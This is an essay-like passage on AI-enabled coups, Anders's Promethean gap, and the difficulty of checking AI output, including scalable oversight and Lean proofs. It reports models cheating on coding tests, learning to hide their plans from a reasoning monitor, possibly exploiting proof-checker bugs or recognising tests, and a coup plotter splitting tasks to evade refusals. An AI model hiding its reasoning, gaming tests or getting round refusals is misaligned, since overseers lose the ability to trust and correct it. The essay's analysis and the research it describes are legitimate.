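Data workers have the least power. Thousands of people, many in Kenya, India and the Philippines, label images and grade models' answers for low pay. Companies need their work to improve models, but a finished model keeps running without it, and the workers are spread across contractors who can replace them.

A coup depends on fewer workers than a lasting regime does. Kapp's coup failed in four days because its opponents could cut off the electricity at once. A modern plotter would have to worry about grid workers, but he could ignore the chip factories until he was securely in power. Over twenty years, a regime that rules through AI needs chips, power lines, spare parts and new data, so it has to keep many people cooperative or automate their work as well.

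Kulveit and colleagues also have to explain why people would not use this power while they still had it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will progress without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is doubtful, because people losing their jobs can strike, riot or elect a government that restricts AI, and any of these could interrupt the progress. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters, whom the studios still needed, struck for 148 days and won limits on how studios may use AI.

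But the screenwriters had a strong union and one small group of employers. Most office workers have neither, and when a company hires fewer graduates each year, there is no obvious time to strike. Governments also fear falling behind rival countries, so a democracy that restricts AI at home may not feel safe doing so for long. Some backlash seems very likely, but it could come too late or win only a delay.

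### Would the machine obey?

A coup leader who replaces his soldiers with machines has to trust them. One commenter in a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argued that such a leader would make it very easy for a misaligned AI, one whose aims differ from those its makers intended, to take power. He would have given it the means to seize power, and he could not easily use people to control it, since he had chosen AI to avoid relying on people.

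This is a serious problem for the plotter, and AI agents have already acted against their instructions. The risk might deter a cautious dictator, but coups attract people who take large risks, and a machine that disobeyed him would not necessarily return power to the public.

Exclusive access is the least certain of the four premises. Since AI companies compete and some publish their models' weights, a plotter's opponents would have AI too. But most of them would not have weapons, command of the police or thousands of the best chips. A head of government might only need to control the systems the state already uses.

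### Models that refuse

If AI is going to do the work of soldiers and officials, one response is to train it to refuse, as they sometimes did. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct the company wants and is used in training. In it, Anthropic writes that people who seize power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and worries that AI could make those others unnecessary. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" and to refuse to help with such seizures of power, even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or the press can hold the people in charge to account, and whether they are acting openly.

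A model's refusal to help could stop some coups. A general who rents a model as an ordinary customer can't retrain it, so if it won't plan the arrest of the parliament, he has to find another model or go back to persuading officers. But copies of one model are more likely than soldiers to all make the same decision. If a thousand soldiers each have a 10% chance of refusing an order, independently of the rest, about a hundred will refuse, and the chance that nobody does is practically zero. If a thousand copies of a model all make the same decision, with a 10% chance of refusing, there is a 90% chance that none of them refuses. This example exaggerates the difference, because real soldiers influence one another and copies can see different information, but one mistake in training could still remove every refusal at once.

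A plotter can also hide his plan by splitting it into harmless-looking jobs. He might ask one copy of a model to list the members of parliament, another to find their addresses and a third to schedule some vans. Soldiers have taken part in crimes this way, but they talk to one another in the barracks and may work out what is going on. Copies of a model may not communicate unless somebody arranges it. A model that refuses all such jobs will also refuse legitimate requests from the police, the electoral office and the company that drives members of parliament to work.

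The bigger objection is that whoever trains the model now controls the check. Anthropic wrote the passage and can delete it. Under the constitution, Claude may object openly but should not use deception or sabotage to prevent Anthropic from correcting or retraining it. This restriction makes sense because a model that resisted correction would be very dangerous if its values had come out wrong. But it also means that a company whose model refused an order, or a government that had taken control of the company, could quickly train the refusal away, whereas an army can dismiss a soldier who won't shoot but can't quickly change his conscience.

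Refusal would also do little about the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe. When an insurer asks a model to process claims and then dismisses its clerks, nobody has given an illegitimate order. If the model refused such work, the insurer would buy another.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend safeguards outside the model, including audits for secret loyalties and rules that prevent any one person from controlling the most capable systems. The audits would help most if the auditors had access to the training itself and did not depend on the company for their jobs. Loeb quotes Mumford's 1954 warning that nobody should imagine "a mechanical cure for this mechanical disease". His warning is too strong for the general who rents his model, but it holds for the company that owns the model, because the model's refusal will last only if some of the company's staff would refuse to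 remove it, or if outsiders would find out in time to stop the removal.

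## What is the Promethean gap, and does evidence support it?

Anders (1956), in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, defined the Promethean gap as the daily widening distance between people and the world of their products. People can refuse to take part in something terrible only if they have some idea of what it is, and Anders thought they had largely lost this ability.

Anders named four forms of the gap. People can *make* more than they can *imagine*, so they can build a hydrogen bomb but cannot picture what it would do. They can *do* more than they can *feel*, so an air force can kill hundreds of thousands of people whom nobody can properly mourn. Their *knowledge* exceeds their *conscience*, so they know about the bomb and live as if they did not. The widest gap is between the *device* and the *human body*, which Anders described as the last straggler in the procession. He based his theory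 of Promethean shame on this gap.

Anders thought unequal capacities probably had a biological use and were not a defect in themselves. They became dangerous only when they grew so far apart that they lost connection with one another. He gave the example of a bomber pilot who was asked by an interviewer what he had been thinking about during his flight. The pilot replied that he couldn't stop thinking about the $175 he still owed on his refrigerator.

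Anders also put rough numbers on the gap. People can murder thousands, he wrote, but can imagine perhaps ten dead and mourn or repent one at most. He gave no source for these figures, and he admitted in the same introduction that he exaggerated on purpose.

### Why a larger crime may be easier

In the same year, Anders, in *Reflections on the H Bomb*, turned the gap into an argument about killing. It runs roughly as follows:

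1. People's feelings have a limited capacity, which stretches very little.
2. Their power to make and destroy things has no comparable limit.
3. Fear, pity and the prospect of remorse hold people back from killing, but only if they can more or less grasp the result.
4. Modern organisations split an action into so many steps that each person sees only his own, which leaves his conscience nothing to work on.
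5. Once the result is too large to grasp and each person does only a small part of the work, the restraint fails.
6. It is therefore easier to bomb a city than to murder one person.
7. People must enlarge their imagination and feeling until these match what they can do.

Anders called the modern person an "inverted Faust". In Goethe's play, the scholar Faust suffers because his knowledge and power are too small for his boundless longings. Modern people have the power, but their feelings are too small for it.

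Anders compared the largest crimes to sounds that people can produce but not hear. In an essay in Compact, Robert Bellafiore quotes his word for such things, "supraliminal", by which he meant too big to notice, as a subliminal stimulus is too weak to notice. Anders thought it pointless to scold the people involved, because someone who has never had the whole deed in view cannot have a bad conscience about it. He said that this produced a "truly infernal innocence".

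The argument mixes two claims. The weaker claim is that feeling stops growing as the harm grows, so that a million deaths feel no worse than a thousand. The stronger claim is that feeling shrinks, so that a million deaths feel less bad than one. Anders held the stronger claim, and wrote that people's inhibitions and regrets were "in inverse ratio" to the size of their deeds. Even the weaker claim is alarming. If a general thinks that destroying a larger city would do more to win the war, and destroying it troubles him no more than destroying a smaller one, he will choose the larger city.

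History supports Anders's claim about distance better than his claim about size. He wrote that the Nazis could carry out their exterminations precisely because these went beyond the killers' moral imagination. Yet German units and their helpers shot well over a million Jews at close range. In July 1942, a police battalion of about 500 men was ordered to shoot the Jews of Józefów, in Poland. Their commander offered to excuse anyone who did not feel up to it, and only about a dozen men stepped forward at first. The battalion killed at least 1,500 people that day. The men could see what they were doing, so a lack of imagination can't be the main reason they did it.

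But the shooting did upset many of the killers, and the SS introduced gas vans partly to spare them. Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s also found that people were more willing to hurt someone from a distance. He told volunteers to give a man what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. 65% of them went up to the highest setting when the man sat in another room, but 30% did when they had to press his hand onto the metal plate themselves. There was only one victim each time, so the difference came from distance, not the number of victims. A bomber crew is far from its victims and also kills a great many of them, and Anders seems to have attributed much of the effect of distance to the number killed.

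### The case of Claude Eatherly

On 6 August 1945 Major Claude Eatherly flew a weather plane over Hiroshima and reported that the sky was clear enough for the bombing. In 1959 Anders read about him in an American news magazine and wrote to him at the veterans' hospital in Waco, Texas, where he was a patient. *Burning Conscience* (Eatherly and Anders, 1962) collects their letters. In the foreword, the journalist Robert Jungk recounts that Eatherly had mailed banknotes to Hiroshima, twice tried to kill himself, forged a cheque, and held up cashiers without taking the money.

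Anders thought that Eatherly committed his crimes out of despair. The country praised him as a hero for what he felt was a monstrous crime, so he committed small ones that a court would recognise. Anders told him that he was "guiltlessly guilty", because he had served as a screw in a machine whose effects he could not see. In Anders's view, nobody could repent 200,000 deaths, so Eatherly's attempt was bound to fail, but it proved that his conscience was still alive. Anders suggested that he send a message to the people of Hiroshima for the next anniversary. Anne Harrington, a scholar of international relations interviewed in *80 years after Hiroshima, the legacy of a Texas pilot lives on* (Suri, 2025), says that Eatherly was the only participant who formally apologised to the Japanese.

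The story soon grew. Time's *Atom-Age Martyr* summed up the legend, in which Eatherly had led the raid, though he had turned for home before the bomb fell. Commentary's *The Eatherly Case*, a review of three books about him, complained that Anders had built a martyr out of unreliable magazine reports and Eatherly's even less reliable letters. William Bradford Huie, who wrote one of the books, thought Eatherly was a vain man who had found that odd crimes brought him attention and kept him out of prison. Ronnie Dugger, who knew Eatherly and wrote another, refuted much of this and considered his work for peace a mixture of vanity and real concern. That seems the fairest verdict, and it would also describe many activists who had no part in a bombing.

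Other facts make it hard to blame Hiroshima for his later breakdown. Jungk mentions that Eatherly had already had a nervous breakdown in 1943, after thirteen months of patrols over the South Pacific. Eatherly also stayed in the air force after the war and flew through a mushroom cloud at the Bikini tests in 1946. Suri writes that he left after cheating in an exam, and then joined a group that wanted to overthrow the Cuban government.

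Even if Anders was right about Eatherly, his case alone is weak evidence of a universal gap. About 90 people took part in the two atomic bombings, and Harrington considers Eatherly the only one who struggled with it for long. Anders could count the others' calm as evidence of the gap, and he also counted Eatherly's distress as evidence, because it showed a man failing to cross it. But many of the others believed that the bomb had ended the war and saved lives, so they may have been calm because they thought they had done right.

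Anders's earlier evidence was no better. In 1956 he wrote about a bomber pilot who had fled to a monastery after trying and failing to feel what he had done. Jungk recalls a very similar rumour about one of the Hiroshima pilots and calls it a myth. The pilot, a major, had become the director of a chocolate factory.

In his first letter to Eatherly, Anders presented President Truman as the opposite case, a man who had announced that he felt no "pangs of conscience". But on 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, noted in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and disliked killing "all those kids". Truman acted only after two cities had been destroyed, but a very large number of deaths, which he knew only from reports, did hold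 him back. The bold version of Anders's theory predicts that they would not.

### Birds, refugees and a girl from Mali

Psychologists and economists have since tested how people respond to large numbers. They call it *scope insensitivity* when people don't value a larger amount of something more than a smaller amount. In the best-known study, from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues told shoppers in Georgia that migrating waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil, and asked how much they would pay for nets to keep the birds out. One group was told that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. That works out to 4 cents a bird in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the last.

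The result looks like strong support for the cautious claim, but the study's design had weaknesses. The questionnaire also gave the deaths as a share of all the birds, from "much less than 1%" to "about 2%", which may have made all three numbers sound small. People also have limited money, so no one was going to offer $8,000 to save the birds. And the oil company Exxon, which paid for the research, stood to gain if surveys of this kind looked worthless, because they had helped to set the value of the damage after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989.

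The economist Richard Carson mentions the sponsorship in *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, where he argues that respondents are not typically insensitive to scope. Even the critics of the birds study accept that answers to some surveys barely change with the size of the problem, but they disagree with its defenders about whether better questions would prevent this. Later work hasn't settled the matter. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) asked Norwegians what they would pay to prevent Arctic oil spills of four different sizes, and their first analysis was ambiguous. People often respond less to size than they should, but how much less depends heavily on the question.

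Birds are also a poor substitute for people. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, wrote of *psychic numbing*, and the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues used the idea to study how people react to human deaths. In a 1997 study, they asked students to judge a plan to save 4,500 lives by bringing clean water to a refugee camp. The students supported it more strongly when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. However, they may have been thinking in percentages (41% of the smaller camp but under 2% of the larger) rather than feeling less for people in a larger group.

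An experiment that Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic published in 2007 came closer to Anders's bold claim. They paid people five dollars to fill in a questionnaire, then invited them to donate some of the money to a charity. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14. A third group, who read both, gave $1.43, as if the statistics had weakened their sympathy.

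This result has not held up well. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the work with about a thousand people and found practically no difference between responses to the girl and responses to the statistics. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley had already found an average correlation of 0.05 between reading about an identified victim and helping, which means that it explained about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in how much people helped. The effect may be larger in special cases, such as a single poor child shown in a photograph, but it is much too small to explain why people destroy cities.

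So the cautious claim has reasonable support, and the bold one has little. These experiments also measured what people would give to save strangers, whereas Anders was writing about what stops people from killing. The difference matters because most people who would not give a dollar to a famine appeal would still refuse to poison a well.

### Exercises before breakfast

Anders wanted people to stretch their feelings by practice. His *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, which he enclosed with a letter to Eatherly, told readers that their first thought on waking should be "Atom". They should then force themselves to feel as much fear as the danger deserved, because he thought they lived in an age of "inability to fear" rather than an age of anxiety. They should also widen their sense of time until people not yet born seemed like neighbours. He thought the exercises could never end, since nobody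 could destroy the knowledge of how to make the bomb. Each generation would have to resolve every day not to use the bomb.

Anders says less about the method in the German book. He wrote that he could give no concrete instructions for what came after the first moment, in which a person recites to himself what he has so far failed to feel. He accepted a comparison with the practices of mystics, except that mystics try to reach God and his readers would be trying to reach something people had built in a factory. He did not know whether the exercises would work, but he thought a moralist had to try them because only an attempt could show whether the limits were fixed.

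People can come to feel more about a mass disaster, at least for a while. In September 2015 newspapers around the world printed a photograph of Alan Kurdi, a two-year-old Syrian boy who had drowned on the way to Greece. By then the war in Syria had killed more than 200,000 people. Slovic and colleagues found that daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees were about 55 times as high in the week after the photograph as in the week before. Within six weeks donations had fallen most of the way back.

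Anders had described this relapse himself, writing that people who briefly take in the danger soon return to "the human dimensions" of their everyday lives, often with relief. He gave no reason to think that the effect of a daily exercise would last longer than that of a shocking photograph, and people who repeat a frightening word every morning usually get used to it. He also thought a proper fear of the bomb should paralyse people or keep them in "a continual state of alarm". That aim is doubtful too, because paralysed people don't negotiate treaties, and an officer watching a radar screen for missiles should be as calm as possible.

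### Can statistics do the work of feeling?

Perhaps people do not need to feel the scale of a harm to act on it, because they can count. Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century, and no health official could mourn them all. Officials eradicated it anyway by recording outbreaks and vaccinating the people around each case.

Institutions can also reunite the knowledge, authority and responsibility that the division of labour separates. In 1960 an American drug company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the official reviewing the application, thought the evidence of safety was too thin and kept asking for more. By the time the company gave up, doctors abroad had found that the drug caused severe malformations in thousands of babies. Kelsey did not need to imagine that harm to hold up the drug, because she had the data,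 the authority to refuse approval and the duty to use that authority.

Anders would not have been reassured, because he wrote that calculation makes every loss finite and therefore acceptable. He thought that planners, with or without a computer to consult, look for the best means and forget to question the end, and that the survival of the world cannot be one of the factors in such a calculation. Bellafiore similarly describes calculation as something people retreat to when their imagination fails. They had grounds for the worry, since nuclear planners had invented the "megadeath", a unit of a million dead, and kept planning.

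Yet the survival of the world can be one of the factors. American regulators value the prevention of one death at roughly $13 million. At that rate, preventing the deaths of all eight billion people would be worth about $104 quadrillion, and removing a one-in-a-thousand chance of those deaths would be worth $104 trillion, close to the world's annual economic output. Counting future generations might make the figure far larger. An official can do this calculation without feeling anything.

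The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that only a larger capacity for feeling can save us. But someone still has to include the world's survival in the calculation and act on the result, and arithmetic gives no one a reason to do either. The people in charge need at least an ordinary concern for one other person and a willingness to multiply it by the number of people at risk, which is much less than Anders asked for. Kelsey had both, whereas the planners who counted in megadeaths could certainly multiply but may have lacked the concern.

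### Whose gap is it?

Dawsey raises a different objection, a Marxist one, asking what becomes of the conflict between workers and factory owners if the gap is a failing of human beings as such. Anders thought it absurd to distinguish a middle-class problem of the atom bomb from a working-class one. He also described the workplace as the birthplace of the conformist, and thought workers were too well adapted to machines to lead any resistance. Dawsey suspects Anders of a fetishism of technology, meaning that he blamed machines for what capitalists do with them, and excused the owners by faulting humanity's weak imagination.

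This is partly right. Cigarette makers knew by the mid-1950s that researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer, and for decades they told the public the link was unproven. An executive who did this may have lacked imagination, but his salary also depended on sales, and no exercise in moral feeling would have removed that incentive.

The bomb is a harder case for Dawsey because the Soviet Union, which had abolished private ownership of industry, also built hydrogen bombs. Profit can't explain the Soviet bombs. Power can, because in both the Soviet Union and the United States a few men made the decision and everyone else learned of it later. Dawsey's objection is therefore stronger as a point about who directs technology than about who owns it.

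Anders had an answer, though he did not develop it far. His claim that everyone was equally unable to grasp the bomb had a democratic purpose. If the president could imagine a nuclear war no better than a miner, no expert had the right to tell the miner to mind his own business. This is a good argument for letting the miner speak, but it does not make the two men equally responsible, since only the president can order an attack.

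The 1956 book gives a second explanation of people's blindness, which fits Dawsey's objection much better. Anders wrote that people stop taking in what they have no power to change, and he listed property relations among the things that shut them out, along with the division of labour, pressure on opinion and political force. He summed this up in the proverb that what I can't do doesn't concern me. He thought this was why many Germans who knew about the killing under Hitler had never really taken it in. If he was right, weak imagination partly results from a lack of power, and giving workers and voters some control over which weapons their country builds might widen their concern more than thinking "Atom" every morning.

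## Is the difficulty of checking AI's work a Promethean gap?

In the Promethean gap, people know how to make a device but cannot imagine or feel what it will do. A physicist in 1954 could explain how a hydrogen bomb worked and still be unable to picture the death of a city. People who rely on AI often have a different problem, a *checking gap*, in which they lack knowledge rather than imagination. A doctor can easily imagine what a wrong diagnosis would do to her patient, but when a model suggests a diagnosis, she may be unable to tell whether it is right or what the suggestion is based on.

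The makers of the bomb also had trouble checking their work. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini that its designers expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react. The fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. But physicists soon understood the mistake, because they already knew the physical laws involved. By contrast, a language model follows rules that nobody wrote down. It acquires them in training as billions of weights, and researchers can so far explain only parts of how these weights produce an answer.

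### Which of Anders's four forms carry over?

The lag of the human body behind the device is the part of Anders's idea that applies best to checking AI's work. In 1956 he wrote that nothing had ever realised surrealism better than a person standing in front of a "computing machine". By 1980 he was complaining, in a passage that Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* quotes, that a computer could produce more data in a second than a thousand men could use in a thousand hours. People who check AI's work face the same difficulty, because they read no faster than people did two generations ago.

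Anders's claim that people can make more than they can imagine applies only partly to AI. Someone who builds a bomb can describe the result in a sentence, even if he can't picture it. But the effects of a general-purpose model depend on what millions of users will ask, so its developer often can't describe them at all and needs a forecast more than a vivid picture.

The gap between what people can do and what they can feel has little to do with the difficulty of checking AI's work. If a government lets a model reject 100,000 benefit claims, no official can pity 100,000 people, so Anders's point about the bomber crew applies here too. But even an auditor who pitied every claimant would have to read the files to find out which rejections were mistakes.

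In the remaining form, people's knowledge exceeds their conscience. The checking gap reverses this, because the checker lacks knowledge. Anders's version fits the people who build AI while believing it to be dangerous, though not perfectly, because their knowledge did change what they did, at least a little. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that a number of researchers and company leaders now think the risk of losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing down soon. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing one kind of training to improve safety, after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved.

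The distinction affects the remedy. *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley* (2019) draws on Anders to recommend that people exercise their moral imagination so that their capacity for responsibility does not weaken as AI spreads. That is sensible advice for an official about to hand benefit claims over to software, but it does not help a programmer find one bad line in ten thousand.

However, the two gaps can make each other worse. Political Theology's *Technological Totalitarianism* quotes Anders on computers that "whirr and hum and assume responsibility" while people stand by, washing their hands. Being unable to check an answer gives people an excuse for not feeling responsible for it, and those who don't feel responsible are unlikely to try very hard to check.

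### Weak judges and strong models

*Scalable oversight* is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully judge on their own. In debate, an early proposal from 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them, in the hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, human judges answered questions about stories they had not read. They were right 60% of the time unaided, and 88% after reading a debate between models that had the text.

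Joshua Engels and colleagues studied in 2025 how quickly oversight fails as the gap in ability widens. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one side tried to deceive and the other tried to catch it. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should take about 91% of the points. They then estimated how often a weaker model could oversee one rated 400 points higher, with help from a chain of models of intermediate strength. The estimated success rates were 51.7% for debates, 13.5% for Mafia (a parlour game about finding hidden killers), 10% for finding a security hole deliberately hidden in a program, and 9.4% for wargames.

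These percentages come from curves fitted to the results, so they are less precise than they look. The large difference between the games is more informative. In a debate, an opponent points out the flaw in the dishonest side's argument, whereas the overseer of a program has to find the flaw alone.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had more encouraging results the same year. They used GPT-4o to monitor a more capable model that sometimes cheated while training on programming tasks, for instance by making tests pass without solving the problem. GPT-4o caught 60% of the cheating when it saw only what the model did, and 95% when it could also read the model's written reasoning, because the model often stated its plan outright. But when the researchers penalised the model for reasoning that looked suspicious, it learned to leave the plan out and went on cheating. A weak judge can therefore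 do well while the stronger model shows its reasoning honestly, but training can unintentionally remove that honesty.

In both studies, the researchers could check people's answers because they knew where the hole was or could confirm the cheating. Salman Rahman and colleagues came closer to public controversy in 2025, when they asked people to judge disputed factual claims about COVID-19. People who read a debate between two AI advisers were right about ten percentage points more often than people who heard from one adviser. To score the answers, these researchers also needed to know which claims were true.

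*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a much larger study without an answer key of this kind. AI models generated research ideas from recent preprints, and 6,749 of the scientists who had written those preprints rated the ideas for novelty, feasibility and the chance of being true. AI judges, including the most advanced models tested, agreed only weakly with the scientists. A small model trained on these ratings did up to 27% better than the advanced ones. So a judge doesn't have to be the most capable model available, provided it has good human judgements to learn from. But this model learned what scientists like, and the scientists in the study preferred ideas that resembled their own, so experiments might still prove their judgements wrong.

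### Backlogs

If AI produces work faster than people can assess it, unassessed work should pile up. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States, who thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and about 25% reported a shrinking one. The scientists also wanted much more help verifying AI's output.

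The backlog is evidence that testing has become the slower step in many laboratories, but weak evidence of a checking gap. Suppose a biologist used to think of five good hypotheses a month and test four. With AI she thinks of ten and tests five. Her backlog now grows by five a month instead of one, even though she understands every hypothesis and knows how to test it. She is short of technicians, money and time for her cells to grow. The backlog also shrank for a quarter of the scientists, which shouldn't happen if machines always produce more than people can assess.

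How often people question or follow up on an answer is a more direct measure. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking the model to clarify, check or revise its answer, and they did so more often when the request needed more expertise. The other two thirds may include both answers they accepted too easily and answers they checked in the laboratory or in a book, which OpenAI could not observe.

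A similar queue can build up in software security. The computer scientist de Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding weaknesses in software. A program's maintainer can confirm a flaw in minutes if the report includes a working attack, but then has to write a repair, make sure it breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it. Many maintainers are volunteers. The problem is still serious, because anyone else with a similar model can find the same flaws and doesn't have to repair anything. But it is a shortage of labour, and AI can supply some of that labour by writing the repairs. If maintainers accept those repairs without understanding them, the queue will get shorter but the checking gap will widen.

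### Seventeen million lines

Mathematicians struggled to check some results before AI's work raised the same problem. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that the greengrocer's pile is the densest way to stack oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after four years the referees said they were 99% certain it was right. Hales then set out to have a computer check every step. Hales (2026) estimates in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that this took about twenty years of human work for 500,000 lines. In 2026 an Anthropic project produced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in eleven days.

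The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof written with Claude in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct.

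They could do this so quickly because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. A small program called a *kernel* checks that each step in the proof follows by fixed rules from earlier steps or from a few accepted axioms. This doesn't require any understanding of the overall argument. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that on the day of release, all 175,187 files compiled without errors, the kernel rejected none of them, and a second, independently written kernel accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

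A kernel can only confirm that the proof establishes the statement in the file, so people also had to check that the statement was the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already written and vetted the statement for Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. The communities copied it into a separate file, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved that exact statement.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of a faulty statement, a straightforward two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers the month before. Of the 290 that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw the words "checked in Lean" might easily have assumed so.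 Some statements are also very long. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

The kernels themselves can be wrong. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding kernel bugs in 2026, and people began to worry that an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. He had not yet seen an AI do so without being told to. He responded with con-leche, a kernel that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. De Moura adds that Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's close supervision, and that the software used to run it could still have bugs.

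Although Claude had also written the Riemann proof, and Sutherland used Claude to run his checks, the proof was checked independently too. Dozens of people compiled it on their own machines, and several kernels, written by different programmers in different programming languages, accepted it. A mistake would have had to get past all of these checks. People can therefore believe the theorem without trusting Claude, which isn't true of most of what AI produces.

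### Knowing that and knowing why

So people know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but at first hardly anyone knew *why*. The Lean and Mathlib communities looked forward to work that would explain the new ideas in the proof, and four days later Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted that the proof still lacked a complete human explanation. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* lets readers explore the proof's files on a map, coloured by area of mathematics. Software guesses each file's area, and it agrees with a language model's reading of the file only about half the time.

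Length was part of the trouble. Reading 17 million lines at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take 590 days. But machine-written proofs are often padded, so their length exaggerates how far behind people are. Hales mentions a proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions that was later pruned from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000. An engineer who relies on the theorem may never need to know why it is true, but a mathematician wants to know because the ideas in one proof help her find the next.

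Anders would probably have recognised something here, since people had made something too big for them to take in. But they were not helpless, as he thought people were in front of the bomb. They built a tool to do the part of the checking that their minds were too slow for, and kept the part they could do, which was reading the statement. That division works only while somebody looks after the definitions. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support formalising mathematics but warn that doing it badly, as fast as possible, would probably cause lasting damage.

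### Where no kernel can help

Machine checking requires a precise statement that everyone accepts as the right one, and fixed rules for reaching it. Few moral or political questions have either. Suppose a model advises a county to close two small hospitals and build a large one. A computer can check the budget and the driving times, but not whether safer surgery for most people is worth a longer ambulance ride for farmers. The county has no agreed rule for weighing one against the other.

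The county could write some rules down, but then people would argue about the rules. Economists have faced the same problem with voting. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of turning voters' rankings into a common ranking can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Tobias Nipkow published computer-checked proofs of the theorem in 2009. The proofs establish that a country must give up one of the conditions, but no computer can determine which one it should be.

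A kernel could still be useful in politics, for example to show that a minister's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. People have never had a kernel for human advice either. They judge an adviser by her record, her interests and what her rivals say about her. They can judge a model the same way, but its record includes few decisions whose results took twenty years to appear, and rival models may have learned from much of the same text.

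Some purely factual questions have no kernel either, and one of the most important is whether an AI system would act against the people in charge of it. Cotra writes that there is no settled way to measure this. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model well behaved or only good at the tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) tries to answer the question for its own models. It claims, among other things, that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training it actually used and its assessment of the finished models. It thinks each argument alone shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

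Whether these arguments add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose a badly misaligned model would pass each of four tests one time in five. It would pass all four only once in 625 times if the tests fail for unrelated reasons, but one time in five if a model that can fool one test can fool them all. Anthropic's arguments probably fall between these two cases. Its experience with earlier models is reassuring only if its assessments of those models worked, so a flaw in the assessments would weaken at least two of the arguments. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

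METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's training or safeguards. This reassurance will therefore weaken as the models become more capable. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

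METR's reviewers lacked evidence rather than imagination. They spend their working lives thinking about how AI could cause a catastrophe. Some of what outsiders lack is secret rather than hard to understand. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could show such evidence to more people, or a government could require it to. The company's stated reason for the cuts was that the information might speed up other AI developers, so publishing it could add to the risk that outsiders want to check.

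## Does Promethean shame explain deference to machines?

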